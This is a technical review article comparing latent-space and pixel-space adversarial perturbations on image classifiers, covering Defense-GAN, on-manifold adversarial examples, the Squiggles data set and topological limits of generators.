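# Semantic Content of Adversarial Perturbations in Generative Model Latent Spaces

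## Latent perturbations and pixel perturbations

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Attackers usually alter the values of individual pixels. Another method, in use since about 2017, works through a generative model, which produces images or text from an internal vector called a latent code. The attacker changes the code, and the generative model produces a new image from it.

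*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) applies a pixel attack and a latent attack to the same handwritten digit. The pixel attack leaves the original digit with random-looking noise over it. The latent attack produces a clean digit in a slightly different hand, with the bottom stroke a little thicker and the stroke above it a little thinner. The classifier wrongly labels both pictures "2". *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) shows similar pairs for other images. Its latent attack removes the collar from a pullover and the tail from a handwritten "8", while its pixel attack adds speckle.

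A thicker stroke or a missing collar is a semantic change, meaning that a person can describe it in terms of content. Speckle is a noise-like change, which has no describable content and is usually faint and spread over many pixels. These pictures are only illustrations, however, and Zhao and colleagues caution that their pixel attack gives substantially different results at other strengths. Researchers disagree about whether latent attacks produce semantic changes in general.

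### Basic terms

Here f is the classifier, x is an image and y is its true label. This is the class of x under the real data distribution, regardless of what f returns. Nobody has direct access to that distribution, so in practice people supply the label.

In most work on pixel attacks, an adversarial example must also lie close to an image that the classifier gets right. A norm budget, ε, sets the maximum distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, no pixel may change by more than ε; under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A small budget is often enough to cause a misclassification. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes a photograph that a standard network recognised as a robin with 98.23% confidence. Changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, too faint for a person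 to notice, made the network name another class.

The perturbation budget is a stand-in for perceptual similarity, which is harder to define. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose the set of allowed changes to capture this similarity, and they leave fuller notions of it than the ℓ∞ norm to later research.

The standard attack within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives little probability to the true label. At each step the attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in every pixel, moves every pixel a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result back to the nearest image within the budget:

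x_next = Π( x_current + α · sign(∇ loss(f(x_current), y)) )

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the projection. A single step of size ε gives the older fast gradient sign method, which Zhao and colleagues used to make their noisy digit.

A generator G, also called a decoder, maps a latent code z to an output. An encoder E maps an image back to a code, exactly in some models and approximately in others. The data manifold is the lower-dimensional set near which real data are assumed to lie. For example, most arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs of faces occupy a thin part of the space of all arrangements. The generator range is the set of all outputs that G can produce. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that a code of k numbers confines the output to a surface of dimension at most k,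 however many pixels the image has. Zhao and colleagues used codes of 64 numbers for digit images of 784 pixels.

A generator's range may not match the data manifold. A generator can produce a smeared image that belongs to no class, and it may be unable to reproduce an ordinary photograph. An on-manifold adversarial example is therefore harder to establish than a misclassified generator output, because it must also lie on the data manifold and keep its true label.

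In this report, a latent perturbation is a change to a generative model's latent code, which the model then decodes. Usage varies, though, and Guo and colleagues also count an attack on the classifier's own hidden layers as a latent-space attack.

### Four families of generative model

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together. For each image, the encoder gives a probability distribution over latent codes, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a code drawn from that distribution, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Each latent code is a short vector. A training penalty keeps the encoder's distribution close to a standard Gaussian, which, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), leaves the latent space well covered.

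A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator's input is a random vector, usually Gaussian, called the latent code. A basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of an existing image requires training another network to estimate it or searching for a code whose output resembles the image.

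*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick et al., 2019) describes a normalizing flow as a simple base distribution followed by a series of invertible transformations. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) explains that running the transformations backwards recovers an image's code exactly, whereas a VAE only approximates it. *Controllable Data Generation by Deep Learning* (2022) notes the drawback that the code must have as many dimensions as the image. The code is in effect the same image in other coordinates, so if the flow's range covers the whole pixel space, every pixel perturbation is also a latent perturbation of some size.

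*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced latent diffusion models, which use an autoencoder to compress an image into a smaller spatial grid of numbers. A diffusion model then learns to generate such grids by removing noise in steps, and the decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. "Latent code" can mean either the grid or the random noise from which generation starts, and attacks exist on both. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, change Stable Diffusion's grid without running the diffusion model. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), a study of driving software, takes a real street scene, works back to a latent code that would have generated it, and searches nearby codes.

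### The two attack problems

Stutz and colleagues write the two attacks in matching form. In the notation used here, δ is the pixel perturbation and ζ the latent perturbation:

| | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | the image x | its code, z = E(x) |
| Problem | maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over δ | maximise loss(f(G(z + ζ)), y) over ζ |
| Bound | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | ‖ζ‖ ≤ η |
| Image given to the classifier | x + δ | G(z + ζ) |

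PGD solves both problems. In the latent version, the attacker encodes the image, adds ζ, decodes the result and computes the loss, then backpropagates the gradient through the classifier and generator to the code. The projection now acts on ζ. Stutz and colleagues set both ε and η to 0.3, but the two values are not comparable, because 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white for a pixel, while for the code it is a distance along each of ten learned coordinates that run from −2 to 2 in their models.

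A small ζ does not guarantee a small change in the image. For very small ζ, the change is approximately J(z)ζ, where J(z) is the matrix of the generator's derivatives at z. This matrix can stretch one direction and shrink another, and it varies with z, so two latent perturbations with the same norm can have very different effects on the pixels. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) searched for the smallest latent perturbation that changed each classifier's answer on photographs of faces and scenes. Classifiers trained on noisy images, which resisted pixel attacks better, did not need latent perturbations with a larger norm than ordinary classifiers did, but the resulting changes in the image were larger.

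Shaar and colleagues write that clipping a latent perturbation "has no principled correspondence" to a pixel limit, and they add a penalty on pixel changes after decoding. The penalty discourages changes beyond 16/255 but does not rule them out. An image that stayed within 16/255 at every pixel would have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 24 decibels, where higher means closer to the original. The full method averaged 22.3, so some of the images must have exceeded the limit. Part of the difference from the original is not due to the attack, because G(E(x)) already differs from x when the encoder is approximate. Encoding and decoding an image with no perturbation gave only 26.0.

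A small ζ also does not guarantee that the true label stays the same. Stutz and colleagues observe that the manifold has no built-in measure of perceptual similarity that would keep the label fixed. They therefore train a separate generator for each class, so that a search starting from a "5" can only produce what its generator has learned about 5s. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the quality of the generators.

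### Searching near an image, and starting from nothing

Zhao and colleagues developed an early and influential latent attack. They trained a GAN together with an "inverter", a network that estimates the code of a given image. They then searched for the code nearest to that estimate whose decoded image changes the classifier's prediction, whereas Stutz and colleagues maximise the loss within a fixed bound. The search draws random codes around the estimate, widens the range until some decoded image changes the prediction, and keeps the closest such code. It uses no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that don't have them.

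The search also works on text, which has no equivalent of a faint change to a pixel. One test used textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a man grilling. When the search changed the second from "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog", one classifier switched from calling the pair a contradiction to calling it an entailment.

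In a pilot study with 20 digit images and 13 responses per question, people found the latent changes more natural than the pixel changes 78% of the time. They thought that 88% of the images made against a weak classifier looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against a more accurate one, which needed larger latent changes before it gave a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume small latent changes keep an image in its class. Some of their own images cast doubt on this assumption. To turn the answer "church" into "tower", the search sometimes changed a tree into a tower, which makes it hard to call "tower" a clear mistake.

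Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, searched for adversarial examples without a starting image. They trained a GAN whose generator takes both a code and a class, such as the digit 7. The search starts from a random code and minimises a sum of three terms. The first is lower when the classifier under attack gives the wrong answer, the second keeps the code near its random starting point so that the results vary, and the third is lower when a separate classifier, trained alongside the GAN, gives the right answer.

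Because there is no original image to take a label from, Song and colleagues showed each result to five paid workers and took the majority vote. The workers could also answer that the image was not a legitimate member of any class. To check this procedure, Song and colleagues ran it on ordinary digit images, and 99.6% of the votes matched the known labels.

Their targets included classifiers with defences against pixel attacks. Adversarial training fits a classifier to inputs perturbed to maximise its loss. As a min-max problem, it seeks the classifier parameters θ that minimise the average of max_δ loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) over the training data, where δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, that a classifier's prediction is the same for every input in a stated set.

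Song and colleagues attacked two certified digit classifiers with images generated from scratch, each constructed so that the classifier got it wrong. The certificates capped the success rate of any pixel attack with ε = 0.1 at 35.0% for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. People confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of the generated images for the first and 88.8% for the second. Song and colleagues note that this does not refute the certificates, because a certificate covers the neighbourhood of particular images and the new images lie elsewhere. They also attacked an adversarially trained digit network, where people confirmed the intended label for 85.2% of the generated images, while the best published pixel attack had a success rate of 10.4%. This comparison is loose because the pixel attack had to stay within a perturbation budget.

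The human votes also show how often the generator failed to produce the intended digit. For images meant to be a "1", workers agreed with the intended label only 48.3% of the time in the attack on one certified classifier and 57.3% of the time in the attack on the other. Without the votes, roughly half of the errors counted for that digit would have been images in which people did not see a "1" either.

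### The two views

On one view, latent perturbations are meaningful because they come from a generator that has learned the distribution of real data. A step in the latent space of a well-trained generator tends to change stroke, shape or clothing while keeping the result close to something that could occur, so an error found this way is an error on a plausible input. Zhao and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues both argue along these lines, and Stutz and colleagues add that a norm on the latent space measures similarity considerably more meaningfully than a norm on pixels. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* extends the claim to perturbations built from differences between generator outputs.

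The opposing view is that decoding from a latent code does not by itself make a change meaningful. The generator can produce poor images as well as good ones, and a search that maximises loss does not favour the good ones, so it will also return artefacts and noise-like errors unless a further constraint or check rules them out. Many latent attacks include one. Stutz and colleagues restrict the generator to one class, and Song and colleagues use human votes. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* adds a loss term based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to steer the search towards shadows and road texture and away from arbitrary changes.

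Shaar and colleagues' perturbations don't fit either description neatly. They are smooth and follow the objects in the picture, unlike the fine texture of a pixel attack. Yet when eight people judged single images as original or modified, they judged 19.0% of the perturbed images to be original, compared with 91.5% of unmodified images and between 11.5% and 19.2% of images from two pixel attacks. The study was small, and participants judged only whether an image looked altered, so it doesn't show whether the alterations meant anything.

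## The case that latent perturbations are meaningful

Supporters of this view argue that pixel attacks mostly find errors on images that would never occur. A classifier learns from real data, which lie on or near the data manifold, and training does little to determine its output elsewhere. Pixel attacks can move an image in any direction, and almost every direction leads off the manifold. Zhao and colleagues object that a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive such images and that its mistakes on them give little insight into how it classifies. If the generator's range matches the data manifold, every error that a latent attack finds is an ordinary generalization error, meaning a mistake on new data from the same distribution as the training data, and a large enough test set would eventually contain a similar image.

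The argument is hard to check on real photographs because nobody knows their manifold. The clearest evidence comes from artificial images made by a generator that the researchers wrote themselves.

### What counts as on-manifold

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example in terms of the real data distribution, p. For an image x with true label y, it is a perturbed version x̃ such that

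f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

The first condition requires the classifier to be wrong. The second requires y to remain the most probable class of the perturbed image, so a "5" that the attack has turned into a convincing "3" does not count. The second condition also applies only to images that could occur, because p defines no class probabilities for others. An off-manifold adversarial example therefore has to get its label another way, usually from its closeness to the original image.

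With real data nobody can compute the second condition, and Stutz and colleagues' class-specific generators stand in for it.

### Pixel attacks leave the manifold

Their main test case was FONTS, a data set they generated by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them by random amounts. The latent code consists of the letter, the typeface and the transformation settings. The drawing procedure is differentiable, so an attacker can follow gradients back to the code. The procedure's range is the data manifold by construction.

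Stutz and colleagues ran a pixel attack on these letters, then searched for the code whose letter was closest to each attacked image. The closest letter was almost always the original, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost at a right angle. If much of it had run along the manifold, another letter would have been closer. They found much the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters with no known generator, where they approximated the manifold around each image with a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

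Latent attacks on FONTS changed the slant, rotation or size of letters, as expected, since the latent code consists of those settings. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold. They used VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder is also trained to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real. The missing tail and collar came from these models, but most changes were milder, affecting the boldness of a stroke or a small detail. In all the data sets, errors were considerably harder to find by latent search than by pixel search.

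Stutz and colleagues concede that some of their latent examples are not strictly on the true manifold, because a learned manifold only approximates it. One example is a misshapen "A" from a learned generator. Their CelebA results were often unrealistic, which they attribute to the quality of the VAE-GANs. Their evidence that latent changes are meaningful therefore comes from small images of letters, digits and clothes.

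### Why nearly every pixel direction leads away

The right angle is less surprising than it sounds. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, repeated the measurement on three data sets and calculated what a random vector would give. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and found directions that span it near each image by slightly changing each number in the image's code and decoding the result. They then split each pixel perturbation into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them, and measured how much of the attack's effect on the classifier's scores came from the on-manifold part alone. In a second experiment, they confined the attack to the manifold at every step and recorded how far it had to move the image.

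| | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions, out of all pixel dimensions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| As a share | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance to an error along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |

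The on-manifold part of a pixel attack has very little effect, which supports the first step of the argument. But the second and third rows nearly agree for the two photographic data sets. Over a short distance a classifier is roughly linear, so each direction contributes to the effect of a gradient-following attack in proportion to the square of the attack's component in that direction. A randomly oriented gradient would therefore put 4.2% of its effect on the CIFAR-10 manifold and 2.4% on the ImageNet one, and Shamir and colleagues measured 4% and 2%. On MNIST, the manifold directions had about four times the effect expected by chance. Pixel attacks leave the manifold mainly because few of the available directions lie along it.

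Shamir and colleagues make the stronger claim that training actively favours off-manifold sensitivity. In their account, the decision boundary first moves close to the image manifold, then develops shallow dimples around the training images so that each lies on the correct side. The classifier's scores affect the training loss only at the images themselves, so training can make the scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold. This lets the dimples stay shallow, so a short perpendicular step crosses the boundary. Their three-dimensional examples show this happening. The evidence for an active preference is weak in the larger data sets, because the perturbations were closer to perpendicular than a random vector only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly.

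Shamir and colleagues' perturbations along the manifold look meaningful on the two sets of small images. When a plane is perturbed toward "bird", its wings get shorter and its colour changes, and when an "8" is perturbed toward "2", its loops open. On ImageNet the changes were too faint to see. The autoencoder also approximated the manifold only coarsely. For CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88, whereas an unrestricted attack needed to move the image only about 0.3. Shamir and colleagues took the directions from the neighbourhood of the reconstruction and applied them at the original image, assuming that the two neighbourhoods are alike.

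Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approached the same question from the classifier's side by estimating how many dimensions are filled by the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They collected a sample of these images by repeatedly starting from random noise and altering it until the network's probability for the class passed 90%. An estimate based on how evenly the sample's variance is spread over directions gave about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10 for natural images of the class. An estimate based on distances between neighbouring points gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for natural ones. A standard ImageNet network showed a similar gap.

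They use a simple model to show why this makes errors easy to reach. The model consists of a random point in a D-dimensional unit cube and a randomly placed flat surface of d dimensions. Each of the D − d directions perpendicular to the surface adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance between them, so the distance shrinks as d grows. With D = 3,072 and a small d, the expected squared distance is about 500. For an ellipsoid of full dimension, with about the volume they estimate for the network's class, it is about 50, and most of that comes from the ellipsoid's limited extent. An image of a dog is therefore never far from some image that the network confidently calls a cat, even though that image need not resemble one. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes resisted pixel attacks better, but even in the most resistant networks, the dimension of the classes was still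 far from that of natural images.

The sampling method favours a high figure because every sample begins as noise, which already fills all the dimensions. Still, the result shows that confident answers occur close to noise images of every kind. Pixel attacks find most of their errors in this vast region, which contains no real images.

### On-manifold errors as generalization errors

If latent errors are ordinary generalization errors, they should become rarer as a classifier's test error falls. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks at each size, and attacked each network in both latent space and pixel space. The success rate of latent attacks fell with test error. The relationship was close on FONTS and EMNIST but looser on Fashion-MNIST, where they suspect that the VAE-GAN's outputs did not resemble real generalization errors closely enough.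 This correlation would be weak evidence on its own, because many things improve when a classifier gets more data. It is stronger evidence because the success rate of pixel attacks did not follow test error in the same way. Stutz and colleagues also found that training on latent perturbations improved accuracy on ordinary test images.

Even when test error is low, on-manifold errors can be nearby. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which the manifold is known exactly. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. Their attack is PGD with a projection that rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its true label.

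One network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack still found misclassified points on the same sphere, at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this must happen for any classifier with a small but nonzero error rate. If a classifier gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, with p at least one half, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

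Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof asks how the errors could be arranged so as to be as far as possible from everything else. The best arrangement puts them all in a single cap around one pole. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly that far, and most points are close to its edge. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

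This supports the claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors that an attacker finds faster. It also weakens the suggestion that they are harmless or easy to train away. Gilmer and colleagues did find that a simpler network, whose form suited the problem, had no errors at all after training on unlimited data. When they trained the same network on one million points instead, it had adversarial examples, although it made no mistakes in random testing.

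The spheres do not show whether an on-manifold error is meaningful, because a person cannot see which sphere a 500-dimensional point is on. The two classes are also completely separate, so there are no hard cases between them.

### Squiggles and labels that a program can compute

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a data set called Squiggles to fill both gaps. Each picture is 60 pixels on a side and shows a single curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself, which people can do by looking. In the main version, a latent code of 1,200 numbers sets the strength, frequency and phase of 300 sine waves, whose sum traces out the curve. The program joins 100 points along the curve with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross, which gives the true label. It then draws the picture from the same points. A picture depends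 on only 200 coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a space of 3,600 pixels.

This arrangement removes an assumption that Kindermans and Staats criticise in the earlier studies by Stutz and colleagues and by Gilmer and colleagues, which treat each class as a separate manifold. A handwritten "7" and "1" can be indistinguishable, so a search confined to the 7s can reach an image that anyone would read as a 1, and the method will still label it a 7. In Squiggles both classes share one latent space, so the search can cross the true boundary between them, and the program reports when it does.

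Data are also unlimited. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66,355,200 different pictures, about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set. It reached 98.75% accuracy on new pictures. The task needs this much data, since the same training procedure gave 89.35% with about 33,000 pictures and 97.95% with about two million.

They then measured how hard each picture was by its distance in latent space from the true boundary. To estimate that distance, they pushed the picture's code towards the other class in attacks of nine sizes, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest size that changed the computed label. The gradients came from a second network, trained on curves of a different mathematical form to make the measurement less likely to repeat the first network's mistakes. An attack can miss the shortest route, so the estimate is an upper limit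 on the real distance.

Of the network's ordinary errors, 53% lay within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 6% of all pictures. In many of these errors, the crossing is a tiny loop or a near touch that a person could easily miss, and Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable.

The two kinds of attack gave very different results:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Latent attack, at its most effective size (0.075) | 94.8% |
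| Pixel attack, ℓ2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |

The latent attack roughly quadrupled the error rate, from 1.25% to 5.2%, while the pixel attack made the network misclassify most pictures without a change that a person would readily notice. The sizes of the two attacks are in different units, so the fair comparison uses the latent attack at its most effective size, which Kindermans and Staats report. Even so, the 94.8% accuracy under the latent attack somewhat overstates the network's robustness, because the attack uses one size for every picture, and an attacker who chose the size for each picture separately would do at least as well.

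The two attacks also produced different kinds of errors. Errors from the latent attack lay closer to the true boundary than typical pictures, though not as close as ordinary errors, and many of the curves looked ambiguous. The pixel attack succeeded on easy and hard pictures alike, including some with large, obvious crossings. This is the best direct evidence that latent perturbations are meaningful. The researchers knew the manifold exactly and checked the label after every change, and latent search found few errors, mostly on difficult cases.

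#### Why a stronger latent attack can make a picture easier

In principle, a pixel attack can never do worse with a larger budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. But the latent attack on Squiggles became less effective beyond a budget of 0.075. This happened because the attack moves the latent code in whatever direction lowers the network's probability for the original label, and on the manifold, moving in that direction often makes the label actually wrong.

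Suppose a curve has a loop whose ends barely cross. A small push shrinks the overlap until the network wrongly classifies the curve as not crossing itself. A larger push pulls the ends apart, which makes that classification correct. A still larger push widens the gap and makes the picture easier to classify than the original. Kindermans and Staats found that as the attack grew, more true labels changed and pictures became easier to classify.

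They could see this only because they recomputed the labels. An experimenter who kept the original label would have counted the last two pictures as successful attacks. No program can recompute the label on real data, so when larger latent attacks succeed more often there, some of the increase may come from miscounts like these.

#### Training with pixel noise

If pixel attacks succeed because they leave the manifold, enlarging the manifold to cover the attacked images should stop most of them. Kindermans and Staats retrained the network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. Over 3,600 pixels, this noise has an expected ℓ2 length of 4.8, which is 32 times the length of the attack, so the attacked images now lay well inside the region the training data covered. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors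 were on images near the true boundary, as with ordinary errors.

The off-manifold explanation predicts this result, but noise also makes a network's outputs vary more smoothly, which would help against small perturbations even if another explanation were correct. The pixel attack also remained much more effective than random noise of the same length.

Pixel perturbations against the retrained network looked semantic, concentrating on the parts of the curve that mattered for the answer instead of spreading a pattern over the whole picture. But when Kindermans and Staats split them into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, most of the effect still came from the off-manifold part. Even on a task this simple, then, a perturbation's appearance is poor evidence of whether it lies on the manifold.

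#### How far the result extends

Doubling the width and height of the pictures made the on-manifold result stronger. Accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. The noise defence did not scale as well. With four times as many pixels, an attack of 0.30 changes each pixel as much as 0.15 did before, and it reduced accuracy to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely, because the space around the manifold grows so quickly with the number of dimensions. They note that noise training had helped much less in earlier work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also accept that some errors on Squiggles, which were relatively far from the true boundary, may be adversarial in the full sense.

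Squiggles and FONTS are small image tasks from 2018 to 2022, with exact generators that no one has for photographs. Latent errors have not stayed rare with learned generators. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that latent attacks succeeded more often than pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, although their latent attacks could change an image a lot and relied on a class-conditional generator to preserve its label.

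## The case that latent search also finds noise-like errors

The generator's range is the data manifold by construction for FONTS and Squiggles, but for photographs it is whatever a network has learned to produce. Critics point out that this learned range can contain two images that look the same to a person but that a classifier puts in different classes, as well as images unlike anything in the real data.

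In a weak sense, such look-alike pairs exist whenever the generator is continuous and the classifier gives its outputs more than one label. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between two codes with different labels, and codes on either side of that change can be chosen close enough together that their images are as similar as one likes. This would happen even with a perfect classifier. The critics therefore need stronger evidence, such as errors on images that clearly belong to one class, or a large change in the classifier's confidence between two nearly identical images.

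### Defense-GAN

Some of this evidence came from attempts to use the generator range as a defence. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, started from the premise that ordinary images lie close to the range of a GAN trained on clean data, while attacked images lie further away. To classify an image x, their method first looks for the nearest generator output:

z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖²

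It runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps from several random codes, keeps the best code, z*, and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. If the generator cannot reproduce the adversarial perturbation, this projection removes it.

In the first results, Defense-GAN restored most of the accuracy lost to attack. The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN brought it back to 98.8%. For pictures of clothing, the same attack reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 10.2%, and the defence brought it back to 87.9%.

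Another experiment by Samangouei and colleagues fits the premise less well. More descent steps improved accuracy on attacked digits only up to a point, after which it fell. The researchers explain that a long search reproduces some of the adversarial noise, which means the generator's range contains at least an approximation of it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the premise directly. They searched the latent space for a code z that minimised

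‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer and c sets the balance between the two terms. The search began at the code of the output nearest to x. It succeeded on every digit they tried, at an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1 from the original. An unrestricted pixel attack on the same classifier needed 1.45, so staying in the range made the attacker go only 1.46 times as far. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, because the image is already a generator output, and the classifier would still get it wrong.

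Shamir and colleagues found a corresponding figure of 3.6 times for digits, using an autoencoder's 16-dimensional manifold. The two experiments used different attacks and classifiers, but we would also expect this gap if the GAN's range were looser than the data manifold.

This result shows that the errors are close to real digits, but not that they are noise-like. An ℓ2 distance of 2.1 is equivalent to switching four or five pixels from black to white. A change of that size would be faint speckle if it were spread over the whole picture, but it could close a small gap in a stroke if it were concentrated in one place.

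The images that Athalye and colleagues found by latent search did not fool the working Defense-GAN. The defence uses gradient descent to find the nearest generator output, but only approximately, so it moved these images to slightly different outputs, which was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore designed a second attack on the approximate projection itself. Gradients computed back through thousands of descent steps are of little use, so they ran the projection normally in the forward direction and, when computing gradients, treated it as a function that returns its input unchanged. This attack had a success rate of 45%, reducing the defended classifier's accuracy to 55%. That result measures how well an imperfect projection protects a classifier from perturbed pixels, while the claim that the generator's range itself contains adversarial examples rests on the latent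 search.

### Searching for two codes at once

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, dropped the fixed starting image. Their attack searches for two codes whose images are nearly the same but whose predictions are as different as possible:

maximise loss(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Here ε is the pixel budget and η is the greatest distance from the generator's range at which the defence still accepts an image. Suppose a pixel attack moves a real image x to x′, and the defence projects them to G(z) and G(z′). Each projection moves an image by at most η and the attack moves it by at most ε, so G(z) and G(z′) are at most 2η + ε apart, which gives the limit. If no pair of codes within this limit produces a large loss, then no pixel attack within the budget can change the defended classifier's output much, however badly the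 projection works. The search enforces the limit with a penalty whose weight it adjusts as it runs.

Jalal and colleagues ran the search on a classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were close enough to count, and the classifier labeled the two images differently in 57% of those. The average divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities was 2.47. A classifier would produce the same divergence if it were certain of its answer for one image and gave that answer a probability of about 8% for the other. This difference is much larger than the continuity argument guarantees.

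However, Jalal and colleagues write that the faces tend to combine features of both classes, and that the two images in a pair often differ in "meaningful (though minute)" ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes. Many of the pairs may therefore be hard for people to classify too. The experiment is better evidence that a tiny semantic change can disproportionately affect a classifier than evidence that latent search finds changes without semantic content.

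They also adapted the search to attack Defense-GAN, fixing the real digit x and looking for a single code whose output was close to x but misclassified. They averaged the loss over random noise added to the output so that the attack would still work if the projection was imprecise. Accuracy fell to 3% with the defence settings that Athalye and colleagues had used, and to 5% with the original settings. These images were generator outputs and also fooled the working defence. However, the distance limit allowed an ℓ2 distance of up to 4.0, equivalent to inverting 16 pixels, which leaves room for visible changes to a stroke.

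### Bridges between classes

The attacks on Defense-GAN look for errors close to real images. A learned range can also extend into regions with no real data. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* that it must do so under certain conditions.

They assume that each class has its own manifold, that these manifolds don't touch, and that real data lie on them with some noise added. They consider the region where data are reasonably likely, meaning that the density p(x) is at least some threshold λ. If the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, there is a threshold at which this region contains all the manifolds but splits into separate pieces, each containing at most one class.

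Most generators, by contrast, draw their codes from a single Gaussian, so the codes form one connected set. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so a generator that covers all the classes must also produce images in the regions between them. The theorem applies to codes drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture has fewer Gaussians than the data has separate pieces, the region where the generator is likely to produce images has the wrong number of pieces, however long the training. At some points, therefore, the generator's density is at least λ and the real density is below λ. A latent search can stop at such a point without leaving the generator's range.

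Jang and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional data sets shaped like moons, spirals and circles. When they trained normalizing flows with one Gaussian too few, bridges appeared between the classes. Flows with one Gaussian per class, trained class by class, mostly kept the classes apart. They then moved points 0.2 off the true curves and used each flow to project them back, as Defense-GAN does. The table gives the average distance between the projected and original points.

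| | Moons | Spirals | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian too few | 0.647 | 1.523 | 0.699 |
| One Gaussian per class | 0.148 | 0.443 | 0.180 |

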